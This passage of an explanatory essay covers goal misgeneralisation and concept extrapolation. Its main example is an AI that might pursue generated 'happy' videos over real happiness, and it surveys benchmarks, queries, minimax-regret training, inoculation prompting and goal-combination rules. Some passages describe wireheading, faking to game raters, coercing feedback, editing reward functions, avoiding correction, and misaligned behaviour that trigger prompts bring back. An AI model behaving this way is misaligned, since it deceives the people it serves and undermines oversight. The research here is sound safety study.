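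The final test uses equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression. According to the post, mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, so only higher scores count. If both classifiers rely on the text, the text classifier is right every time and the expression classifier is right half the time, which averages 0.75 even though the algorithm has found only one reading.

Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 across mix rates from 0% to 30%. This low range was difficult for DivDis, which works best at a mix rate of around 50%, where word and expression are statistically independent. These are the company's own figures, and it had not yet published the method. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, describes the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), which the company also applied to video games. It says that ACE uses unlabelled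 data and diversification but calls the algorithm proprietary, which makes the approach hard for outsiders to assess.

Koen Holtman, a commenter on the post, thought the benchmark was closer to clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups, than to dealing with unfamiliar situations. An algorithm could first sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, then use the labelled pictures to identify cluster A as happy and cluster B as sad. One classifier would group C with A and D with B, and the other would do the reverse. Holtman didn't expect this simple version to win, because the first step ignores the labels, but he suggested that more specialised clustering methods could do better. If clustering failed, he added, that might mean the data needed more than two classifiers.

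His comparison shows how much the benchmark settles in advance, since there are exactly two readings and the data already includes cases that separate them. Another commenter asked what would stop people from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the text. Armstrong's side regarded this as cheating because it would use a person's knowledge of which features matter. Holtman agreed that it would be cheating on the benchmark, but pointed out that anyone buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. The company replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool to help engineers detect and correct unexpected splits in a system already in use.

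HappyFaces also leaves out the hardest part of the happy-video example. In HappyFaces, the word and the expression are both visible in the picture, so a network can find either reading from the picture alone. But a recording of a living person and a perfect generated copy could be identical files, and every head of a network must give identical files the same output. To produce R1, the learner needs inputs or background knowledge about where the files come from.

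### Valuing the causes of an observation

A commenter on Armstrong's post about the videos proposed building that knowledge into the way the AI assigns value. Most networks map an input directly to a score. The commenter suggested that the AI should instead model how its observations arise and assign value to the hidden causes in this model. It would treat a smile as evidence of a good state of mind and value the state of mind.

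Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person is happy. It then receives genuine footage of her smiling. If she would smile with a probability of 0.9 when happy and 0.2 when unhappy, the chance that she is happy rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the AI generates the same footage itself, then in its model, the smile comes from a graphics program. The footage would look the same however she felt, so the chance that she is happy stays at 50%. Generating the clip therefore gains a point for an AI that values videos but not for one that values her happiness.

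Attaching value to causes doesn't determine which cause to choose. The video player and the files are enough to explain what the AI receives, which favours R2. The commenter therefore wanted the AI to prefer explanations in which other agents' mental states predict both the videos and their labels. This would favour R1 over R2, but it doesn't rule out the label reading, because a rater's approval is also another agent's mental state, and it predicts the labels even better. Armstrong answered that the proposal resembled his own vague idea of defining wireheading (an AI taking control of its reward signal) and telling the AI to avoid it.

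The AI also needs the right causal model, and observation alone may not supply one. Suppose that happy people smile in all the footage and unhappy people never do. The AI might learn that happiness causes smiling or that smiling causes happiness. Both models fit the footage, but an AI with the second would try to make people happy by forcing them to smile. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies this kind of disagreement and looks for the intervention that takes the fewest resources among those on which two such models make different predictions. It also cites an earlier finding that systems trained to imitate experts can fit the demonstrations perfectly while responding to the wrong causes.

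Even an accurate model might not label any of its variables "happiness", as Christiano and colleagues feared about the diamond. *The Pointers Problem* discusses how to direct a learner to the right part of a model. Many hope that a learner could model a person as a combination of values, beliefs and irrationality, and that developers could then extract the values. The essay questions whether values and beliefs are separate enough for this, and warns that compact ways of pointing to what people value seem to bring back wireheading and the manipulation of humans.

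Armstrong is more hopeful about the video example. In the AXRP interview, he concedes that the reading that stops at the signal will always fit the training data best. But he thinks an AI with a good world model would not find it hard to consider that people exist outside the videos and that the two kinds of clip correspond to their happiness and sadness. He expects this reading to rank below R2 but far above readings that connect the videos with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If he is right, an AI that listed its candidates in order would reach R1 fairly soon. Armstrong calls his view a strong belief he has not proven. His early mathematical theory of splintering doesn't settle the question, because it is general enough to produce simple examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails.

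### Whether extrapolation could be fully automatic

There is also an argument that no method can always extend concepts correctly without further help from people, unless somebody has already built a complete understanding of human values into it. Suppose a method never gives a wrong label and can always label at least one case beyond its examples. Developers could add the new label to the examples and run the method again. If they repeated this indefinitely, the method would eventually classify every possible case correctly. A modest set of examples would then settle every future question about the concept, including what people would value in situations nobody has imagined, which seems possible only if the method already contained that understanding.

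In one illustration, a robot surgeon has learned what a healthy dog is and finds a plan that would turn a dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and mirroring is an equally simple geometrical operation. Nobody would mind if a diamond were mirrored. The learner needs information about what people want from a healthy dog to recognize that mirroring matters for the dog, and the person who supplied the examples may never have heard of mirror-image molecules.

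The main reply is that the process could stop early. A cautious method might label only the cases that its examples clearly settle, such as their logical consequences, and leave the rest unlabeled. It would then never label the mirrored dog, so its success on easier cases would not imply a complete theory of human values.

Producing candidates is less demanding because the learner doesn't have to know which reading is correct. The robot surgeon could list "all its organs work" and "it can live a normal life" as two possible meanings of "healthy" without knowing which one the owner meant. It would still have to think of the second meaning before the operation.

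## How the readings can be told apart after training on the examples

The videos fit both R1 and R2, so a learner that has produced both needs more information to choose between them. The obvious person to ask is the one who supplied the videos. If the two goals are equally likely and no others are possible, a reliable answer to one yes-or-no question is enough, because only one bit of information is missing.

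### Choosing the question

The question has to be about a case where the two goals predict different answers. Suppose the AI can ask a person to mark one clip as "happy" or "not happy". Let a be the probability of the answer "happy" if the person has R1 in mind, and b the probability if the person has R2 in mind. The information the AI can expect from the answer, in bits, is

I = H((a + b) / 2) − (H(a) + H(b)) / 2

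Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely.

For an ordinary clip of a happy person, a and b are both 0.99, so I is 0 and the question is useless. For a generated clip of a person who does not exist, a might be 0.01 and b 0.99, which makes I about 0.92. The AI can calculate I for every case it can think of and ask about the case with the highest value.

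In the HappyFaces benchmark, a learner with one classifier for expressions and another for words could ask a person to label a smiling face marked "SAD". If the person answers "happy", the learner can label every other picture by its expression, so the answer tells it more than an ordinary label would. A network with only one reading would treat the same picture as one more training example and might learn it as an exception.

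One question may not be enough if the classifiers are imperfect. If the intended classifier is right in 80% of the cases where the two disagree, a single label identifies it correctly 80% of the time, and the majority of five labels does so about 94% of the time. More candidates also require more questions, because each answer can at best halve the list. Eight equally likely goals need at least three questions, and a million need about twenty.

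For goals, a comparison may work better than a label. The AI could ask whether the person would prefer a happy person whom nobody films or a generated video of a happy person. R1 gives a higher reward to the first and R2 to the second, whatever scale each uses. Aligned AI's ACE algorithm also relies on a one-bit query.

But the answer settles only the choice between the goals on the list. Someone who chooses the unfilmed person has rejected R2 but hasn't said whether the AI should create new happy people or help existing ones. Like the raters' labels, the answer can't be evidence against the label reading. The cases where two goals differ most may also be so strange that people's answers to them are unreliable, so the AI may have to use a less informative case that people understand.

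### Questions that people cannot answer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, told Armstrong that he was cautiously optimistic about generating several hypotheses and detecting when they conflict. He was much less sure what a future AI should do once it detected a conflict. When two image classifiers disagree, developers can show a person the pictures in dispute. But in an advanced AI, the conflict might be between two abstract concepts, each too complicated for anyone to inspect, and Byrnes did not know how to write code that would turn such a conflict into a question.

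An AI that wanted to learn what the person meant could use its own intelligence to phrase the question. Byrnes pointed out that the query would then no longer safeguard that part of the AI's motivation. An AI that already wanted to do what people meant would ask helpful questions, but the query was supposed to help give it that goal.

Sometimes the person has no answer. Armstrong doubts that there is one right way to extend a concept such as liberty. He imagines someone genetically engineering a humanoid race that strongly wants to be enslaved but does not enjoy it. Respecting people's wishes used to mean protecting them from slavery, but for this race the two conflict. People would have to develop their moral views before they could answer, so an immediate answer might reflect little more than how the AI phrased the question.

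### Judging from a screen

A person judging from a screen may not be able to tell a clip of a happy person from a good fake. If the AI shows both without saying where they came from, the person will mark both as "happy", and the answers will fit R1, R2 and the label reading, just as the original videos did.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner accounted for the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

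In their theory, a person values certain features of events, and the worth of an event is the sum of its features multiplied by the person's weights. But the person's rating depends on the features they believe are present:

true worth = Σ (actual amount of feature) × (weight)

rating = Σ (believed amount of feature) × (weight)

Suppose a rater gives happy people a weight of 1 and fakes a weight of −1.

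| Clip | What it contains | What the rater believes | True worth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip | A happy person | A happy person | 1 | 1 |
| Convincing fake | A fake | A happy person | −1 | 1 |
| Crude fake | A fake | A fake | −1 | −1 |

If the rater sees only genuine clips and convincing fakes, the weight on fakes never affects a rating. A goal that gave each fake +10 would fit the ratings as well as the true goal does. Lang and Forré describe the remaining ambiguity as the differences in true worth that result from changing the weights without changing any rating.

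Adding the crude fake solves the problem for a learner that knows what the rater believed. The learner can infer the weight on fakes from the rating of −1 and apply it to the convincing fakes too. Lang and Forré give a similar example about computer code, in which an evaluator misses a security flaw in one program but notices a flaw in another. A learner that treated the ratings as correct would instead find that convincing fakes earn 1 and crude ones −1, as the label reading predicts.

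In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a sum of scaled versions of the combinations people believe they have seen. A few ratings may then be enough. In another of the paper's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The learner knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she perceives in each, so it can work out from her four ratings exactly how much she likes each feature.

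Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a complete list of the features people care about or an exact account of what they believe. They show that a model of the rater's beliefs does not have to be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large pre-trained AI model, but their paper is purely theoretical and does not test this. They also assume that people can assign a number to what they think they see.

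The AI could avoid the problem by telling the person which clips it generated. That would make the question informative if the AI is honest and the person believes it.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

Developers can also put the learner in situations where R1 and R2 earn different rewards. The CoinRun experiments showed that a few such situations can help, but ordinary training gives them little weight if they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes searching for the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned, and training on those.

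Their main example is a mouse in a maze. Its true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. In a separating case, some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually a separating case. Separating cases make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

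Let V(π; Λ) be the average true reward of policy π over a mixture of mazes Λ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high V on the training mixture, but it rarely finds the very best one, so suppose it stops at any policy within ε of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and for which

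V(π; deployment) < best possible V − β × C

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 10 of 1,000 training mazes, so α is 1%. A mouse that always runs to the corner finds the cheese in the other 990 and scores 0.99. If ε is 2%, training may accept this policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the mouse will score only 0.1. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't predict how often training will produce it.

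The alternative is to minimise the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the mazes:

minimise over π: maximum over Λ of [best possible V(Λ) − V(π; Λ)]

An adversary facing the mouse that runs to the corner would choose only the ten mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1. The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret satisfies

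V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V − ε

This follows because the mouse can see the whole maze. Some policy is therefore optimal in every maze, so the smallest worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has at most ε regret on any mixture of mazes, including the one in deployment. If the agent sees only part of its situation, as an AI that sees only files would, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee is weaker.

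Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In the corner task, a mouse given ordinary training on randomly chosen mazes misgeneralised until about 10% of the mazes were separating cases. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner task, and some worked below that.

The most advanced method kept a collection of mazes where the agent's regret was high, made small changes to them and added any new mazes that also caused high regret. When it could calculate the best possible score in each maze exactly, it was highly robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of separating mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000. If the original mixture had no separating mazes, the method could succeed only if its changes created some.

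Without exact scores, regret is harder to measure. The practical version estimated the best possible score in a maze using the best score the agent had achieved there. In the third task, where the mouse collected keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests. The method therefore underestimated regret in the mazes that separated the readings, and it did worse than ordinary training.

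Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the cases that separate the readings, though they acknowledge that it may not be in practice. This assumption is a serious restriction for the happy videos. Suppose raters reward convincing fakes as much as real happiness. When faking is easy and helping people is hard, an AI that tries to help will have high regret under that reward. The adversary will then choose many such situations, finding them faster if it is more capable, and training will teach the AI to make fakes.

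Developers must also be able to create cases that separate the readings before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators or learned models of the world, in which an AI could practise with powers it does not yet have. The simulation would still need to contain people whose happiness the developers could measure without the simulated video feed.

### Correcting the goal after deployment

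An AI that keeps learning might correct its goal without such a search. Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in such an AI. When a mistaken goal leads the AI to try something new, the resulting reward changes its estimate of how good that action was. An AI that started generating videos would find that people disliked them, and would stop.

Byrnes makes two exceptions. The agent may do something irreversible, such as editing its reward function or copying itself, or it may deliberately avoid the situations that would reveal its mistake. The agent in Shah and colleagues' game gave a simple example of irreversible damage when it cut down every tree.

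Continued feedback also moves the AI's goal only towards whatever earns good feedback. If people punish an AI for making obvious fakes, pursuing R2 earns less reward, but seeking their approval does not. The AI may then earn a reward for a fake that nobody detects, which strengthens the label reading. Byrnes himself warns that a capable agent rewarded for positive feedback could score highly by forcing people to give it.

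Another participant objected that Byrnes was imagining only slightly unfamiliar cases. They argued that an AI that can turn stars into cities cannot learn from everyday rewards what kinds of minds to create, and that people could not judge an AI's solutions to problems too hard for them. Byrnes agreed that no reward function for judging an AI's behaviour would remain reliable all the way to superintelligence.

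### Asking for the unwanted reading during training

Developers can change how a model learns from the examples without changing the examples or collecting more feedback. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained normally learned both habits and applied them to other questions. To teach only the capitals, the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training. The resulting model almost always answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals during training instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

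Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability, falls from about 10 bits to 0.07 bits, so training puts little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

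A further experiment supports this explanation. After the researchers taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" also worked as an inoculation. A similar association between an assistant called Alice and capital letters worked less well.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave far fewer harmful answers to ordinary questions when the instruction was removed. They still wrote insecure code, however. Instructions that did not describe the unwanted behaviour had little effect.

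Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a shortcut more like the one in the happy videos. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance did badly. When they told the model during training that reviews about ambiance scored higher, it relied on ambiance much less afterwards. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

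Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction usually works better the more strongly it produces the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Developers also have to know the unwanted reading in advance. They know it for the happy videos, so they could tell the AI during training that only the video counts. This might reduce the pressure to learn R2 without creating any pressure to learn R1. The restaurant data gave the model something better to learn from, because the opinion was in the text of the review. The happy videos contain evidence of happiness, but nothing in them rewards happiness off camera.

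### Unwanted readings that come back

Inoculation may confine an unwanted reading to certain contexts without removing it. Tan and colleagues noticed that their models could become misaligned again when given certain instructions, including "You write secure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this more closely in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). One of their datasets contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question used the same format as the training data.

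Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this. But when the researchers restored the instruction, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. It also did so fairly often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior.

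Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code presented as educational gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the educational requests. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. Before these results, training on this data had seemed not to cause emergent misalignment, and Tan and colleagues had suggested that the educational setting worked as an inoculation.

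Adding good examples can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python strings, the figure rose to 25%. The good examples had taught the model to behave well in conversations, but it kept the unwanted reading for anything that looked like code.

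Training a model on its own answers may help. Models learn this way in reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The model then gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the original inoculation prompt, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers, and it no longer gave any under similarly worded instructions. Training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

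Later experiments suggest why the triggers are hard to predict. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back the unwanted behaviour more strongly when they produced internal activity like that seen during the inoculated training. Similar activity predicted the effect better than similar wording did, but the study covers only two behaviours and doesn't establish that the activity causes them to return. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes inoculating a model earlier in training with an invented word. Misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt contained the word "quarantine", and negating the inoculation prompt often failed to prevent it.

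A possible remedy is to vary the instructions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt only for examples that show the unwanted trait, and giving the clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the trait. For the happy videos, even an ordinary request that mentions filming could be a trigger, so an AI might pass every test of R1 but return to R2 when someone asks it for a video.

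### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the model's internal activity. Developers first identify the directions in that activity that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove those components, so training cannot build the new behaviour on them. If x is the activity and v a direction of length 1, the model continues with

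x' = x − (x · v) v

In the earlier model of the wolf classifier, this would mean setting the snow signal to 0 during training. The weight on snow would then stay at 0 while the weight on the animal's face grew to 1. After training, a husky in snow would score 0 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = −1, and the classifier would correctly label it a husky. In a real network, however, a direction may represent several things at once, so removing it may also damage something useful.

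*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with inoculation prompting and other methods in nine settings. On average, ablation balanced learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one less well than the best methods did, but the results were too uncertain for firm conclusions. Ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting in three settings where no prompt could reliably produce the unwanted trait.

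In their own method, Riché and colleagues first train an adapter, a small add-on to the network, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns the new task, then discard it. Like an inoculation prompt, the adapter already produces the unwanted trait during training, so there is less pressure on the model to learn it. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting but preserved less of the wanted trait.

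One of their tests is unusually close to the problem with the videos. They trained a model on French text written entirely in a cipher, hoping it would learn to answer in French but not in the cipher. It never saw an ordinary French word in this training, just as the AI with the videos never sees happiness off camera. With the adapters, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. The model could answer in plain French because it already knew the language, and the developers could check its answers by reading them.

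## How an agent can pursue several candidate goals at once

An AI that has to act before people can tell it which goal they meant could maximise Armstrong's cautious combination, log R1 + log R2. The logarithms keep this single objective from neglecting either goal. Without them, an AI that gives each goal a probability and maximises its expected reward will often choose one goal and ignore the other completely.

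### Why uncertainty alone does not produce compromise

Armstrong illustrated this in 2019 with a robot in a row of three squares. On each turn, it can move one square or stay still. One candidate goal gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to "left" being the correct goal and 49.9% to "right". If it maximises the probability-weighted sum of the two goals, a turn on the left is worth 0.501 points and a turn on the right 0.499. It therefore goes left and stays there forever, although "right" is almost as likely to be correct.

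Armstrong argues that even an agent that cared only about the right square should accept, in advance, a policy of committing to the likelier goal. Suppose the agent must choose the robot's rule before learning which goal the evidence will favour, and each is equally likely. If the robot commits to the likelier goal, the agent has an even chance of a point on every turn, or half a point per turn on average. If the robot walks back and forth, it is on the right square only one turn in four, so the agent averages a quarter of a point. The agent would object to committing only after learning that the evidence favours "left".

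The happy videos may not meet the conditions of this argument. R1 might not have an even chance of coming out ahead, because a learner that favours simple goals, or goals close to its input, will usually give R1 the lower probability. An agent that cared about R1 would then want a different rule. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to secure. In the robot example, the two squares are equally easy to reach, whereas videos may be far easier to produce than happy people. A thousandth turn on a square is worth as much as the first, and no square serves both goals. The robot also can't learn anything more about its goal. If it could ask someone, committing immediately to the more likely goal would usually be a mistake.

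Uncertainty about the goal can have no effect on what an agent does. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an AI that knows its stated goal may differ from the true one, but not in which direction. Suppose the stated goal is R2, and the AI treats R2 + R1 and R2 − R1 as equally likely to be the true goal. Their average is R2, so the AI makes videos exactly as if it were certain of R2.

The agent needs some knowledge that breaks the symmetry, for example that hardly anyone would want R2 − R1. Armstrong suggests that it would help just to know that maximizing the stated goal is worse than following some default policy. A commenter replied that the AI might then find a different extreme policy that this knowledge doesn't cover.

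### Dividing a budget

Suppose the AI has a budget of 100 units. With one unit it can make one person happy or generate 1,000 synthetic videos, and it considers R1 and R2 equally likely. If it spends x units on people, then R1 = x and R2 = 1,000 × (100 − x). The plain sum is

R1 + R2 = 100,000 − 999x

This is highest when x is 0, so the AI buys 100,000 videos and helps nobody. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure of R1 before it spent anything on people.

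If the AI maximises a sum of its candidate goals, the policy it chooses depends on the scale used for each goal. Doubling every reward under one goal leaves that goal's best policy unchanged but gives the goal more influence on the sum, as *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* explains. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the best policy nor the goal's influence. The AI can't tell from the videos how many clips one happy person is worth, so it needs a way to rescale the goals before adding them (normalisation).

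The simplest method in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, called min-max, scores each goal's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. The essay criticizes this method for giving the worst outcome too much weight. Suppose the AI could also spend a unit making someone miserable, which R1 scores as −1. R1 would then range from −100 to 100, and each happy person would add 0.005 to the rescaled score instead of 0.01. A thousand videos would still add 0.01, so the AI would buy only videos, even though it would never have made anyone miserable.

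Another method compares the best policy with a random one. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* calls this idea attractive but notes that "random policy" is not well defined. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most such methods as measuring how much of its reward an agent would give up to replace one outcome with another. The methods differ in which two outcomes they compare.

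If misery is not an option, min-max normalisation makes a unit worth 0.01 under either goal. The AI is then indifferent between all ways of dividing the budget, but if R2 becomes even slightly more likely than R1, it again spends everything on videos. Normalisation removes the advantage videos had from being cheap but leaves the AI in the same position as the left–right robot.

The sum of logarithms behaves differently:

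log R1 + log R2 = log x + log 1,000 + log (100 − x)

The price of videos appears only in log 1,000, which is the same however the AI divides the budget. The total is highest where a small change in x makes no difference to it:

1/x − 1/(100 − x) = 0, so x = 50

The AI divides its budget equally, making 50 people happy and generating 50,000 videos. It would still divide the budget equally if one unit produced a billion videos, because a logarithm responds to proportional changes. When the AI has put only 10 units into people, moving an eleventh from videos to people raises R1 by 10% and lowers R2 by about 1.1%, however many videos a unit produces.

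The AI can also weight the logarithms by probability. If the weights are p and 1 − p, the condition becomes p/x = (1 − p)/(100 − x), so x = 100p. With a weight of 0.01 on R1 and 0.99 on R2, one unit goes to people and 99 to videos. A weighted sum without the logarithms would give people nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, arrive at the same formula from another direction. They ask how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, and they treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. A standard answer to bargaining problems, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product

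(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values of an option under the two theories, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values under each theory if the negotiation fails. The logarithm of this product is p₁ log (u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log (u₂ − d₂), so the prudent mix is a Nash bargain with d₁ = d₂ = 0.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that listing a theory twice gives it no extra influence, provided the copies share its probability. Without weights, the second copy would increase its influence. If the AI listed R2 twice under slightly different descriptions and summed the three logarithms without weights, videos would get two-thirds of the budget.

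### Where zero lies

A sum of logarithms does not need a common scale, because multiplying R1 by a constant only adds a constant to log R1. But it does need a zero point. Suppose R1 also counts K people who are already happy, while R2 counts only new videos. The AI now maximises log (K + x) + log (100 − x), so it spends

x = (100 − K) / 2

on people. If 40 people are already happy, it spends 30 units on making others happy. If 100 or more are, it spends nothing on them. The world already contains far more than 100 happy people, so the prudent mix in this form would buy only videos, just as the plain sum did.

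Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that it is unclear where the zero point should lie, since moral theories do not actually negotiate and nothing would happen if they failed to agree. They suggest using the worst available outcome according to each theory, the average result of a lottery between the theories, or the result of doing nothing. For R1, the last option would mean counting only the people the AI had made happy.

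A candidate goal stuck at zero causes a different problem. Imagine a third goal, R3, of cheering up one particular person in the videos who has since died. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so if R3 is 0 whatever the AI does, every plan has a total of minus infinity and the AI has no basis for choosing between them. Suppose instead that each unit spent on a far-fetched technology produces an expected gain of a billionth of a point under R3. If the AI takes logarithms of expected rewards, it spends a third of its budget on R3 despite the poor return, because the low rate of return changes every plan's total by the same amount.

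Adding a constant removes the infinity. With log (1 + R3), the AI puts nothing into the hopeless technology, and when maximizing log (1 + R1) + log (1 + R2), it still puts about 49.5 units into people. But the constant also makes the choice depend on how each goal is measured again. If R1 counted people in billions, 50 happy people would raise it by only 0.00000005, and the AI would buy only videos.

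### Worst cases, regret and lotteries

An AI can also combine goals without using probabilities. The worst-case rule, which kept Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot off the lava, chooses the plan whose lowest score under any goal is highest. For the raw numbers in the example, the two scores should be equal:

x = 1,000 × (100 − x), so x ≈ 99.9

Almost the whole budget goes to people, because they are expensive and their numbers are hard to raise.

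Minimax regret, the rule that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for the mouse, minimizes the largest shortfall. Here the adversary chooses the goal instead of the maze. The regret is 100 − x under R1 and 1,000x under R2. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x ≈ 0.1, so almost the whole budget now goes to videos. If the AI first rescales both goals to run from 0 to 1, both rules divide the budget equally.

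In a lottery, the AI picks one goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursues only that goal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the "random dictator". The lottery gives people either 100 units or none.

The table shows what each rule needs and how many of the 100 units it spends on people when R1 and R2 are equally likely.

| Rule | Needs probabilities | Needs a common scale | Needs a zero point | Units for people, raw scores | Units for people, rescaled |
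|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | No | 0 | Any number (a tie) |
| Weighted sum of logs | Yes | No | Yes | 50 | 50 |
| Worst case | No | Yes | Yes | 99.9 | 50 |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | No | 0.1 | 50 |
| Lottery | Yes | No | No | 100 or 0 | 100 or 0 |

The rules that ignore probabilities give a far-fetched goal the same influence as a likely one. If R1 were 99% likely, the worst-case rule and minimax regret would still put half the rescaled budget into videos.

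The worst-case rule also has the same weakness as the logarithms when a goal is stuck. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong shows that an AI with this rule could give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of raising the worst score. Minimax regret avoids this problem because if no plan can improve R3, its regret is 0 under every plan, so R3 doesn't affect the choice.

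Tossing a coin for the entire budget gives both goals the same average result as splitting it equally, 50 happy people and 50,000 videos. The two options therefore score the same under the prudent mix if the AI takes the logarithm of each goal's average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious flaw in their bargaining approach, since people who want to split a charitable donation between two causes would not usually be just as happy to toss a coin for it. An AI that takes the logarithm of each possible outcome and then averages would never accept the toss, because one goal is certain to end up at 0.

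A comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* mentions another option, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Each candidate goal gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates decide what to do. Under simple majority voting, a goal with 50.1% of the seats could win every vote. Under Nash bargaining, the delegates choose the option that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of their gains over having no deal. If they hold a lottery whenever they can't agree, each side will accept only a deal at least as good as what it expects from the lottery.

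### Plans that serve both goals

The left–right robot has to sacrifice one goal to serve the other. Armstrong then adds two squares where it does not. One gives 0.7 points per turn under "left" and 0.5 under "right", and the other gives 0.5 and 0.7. With the same probabilities as before, the robot expects

0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60

points per turn on the first of these squares, compared with 0.501 on the left square. It goes to the shared square and stays there, although it is still maximising a plain weighted sum. It would return to the left square only if the probability of "left" rose above 62.5%.

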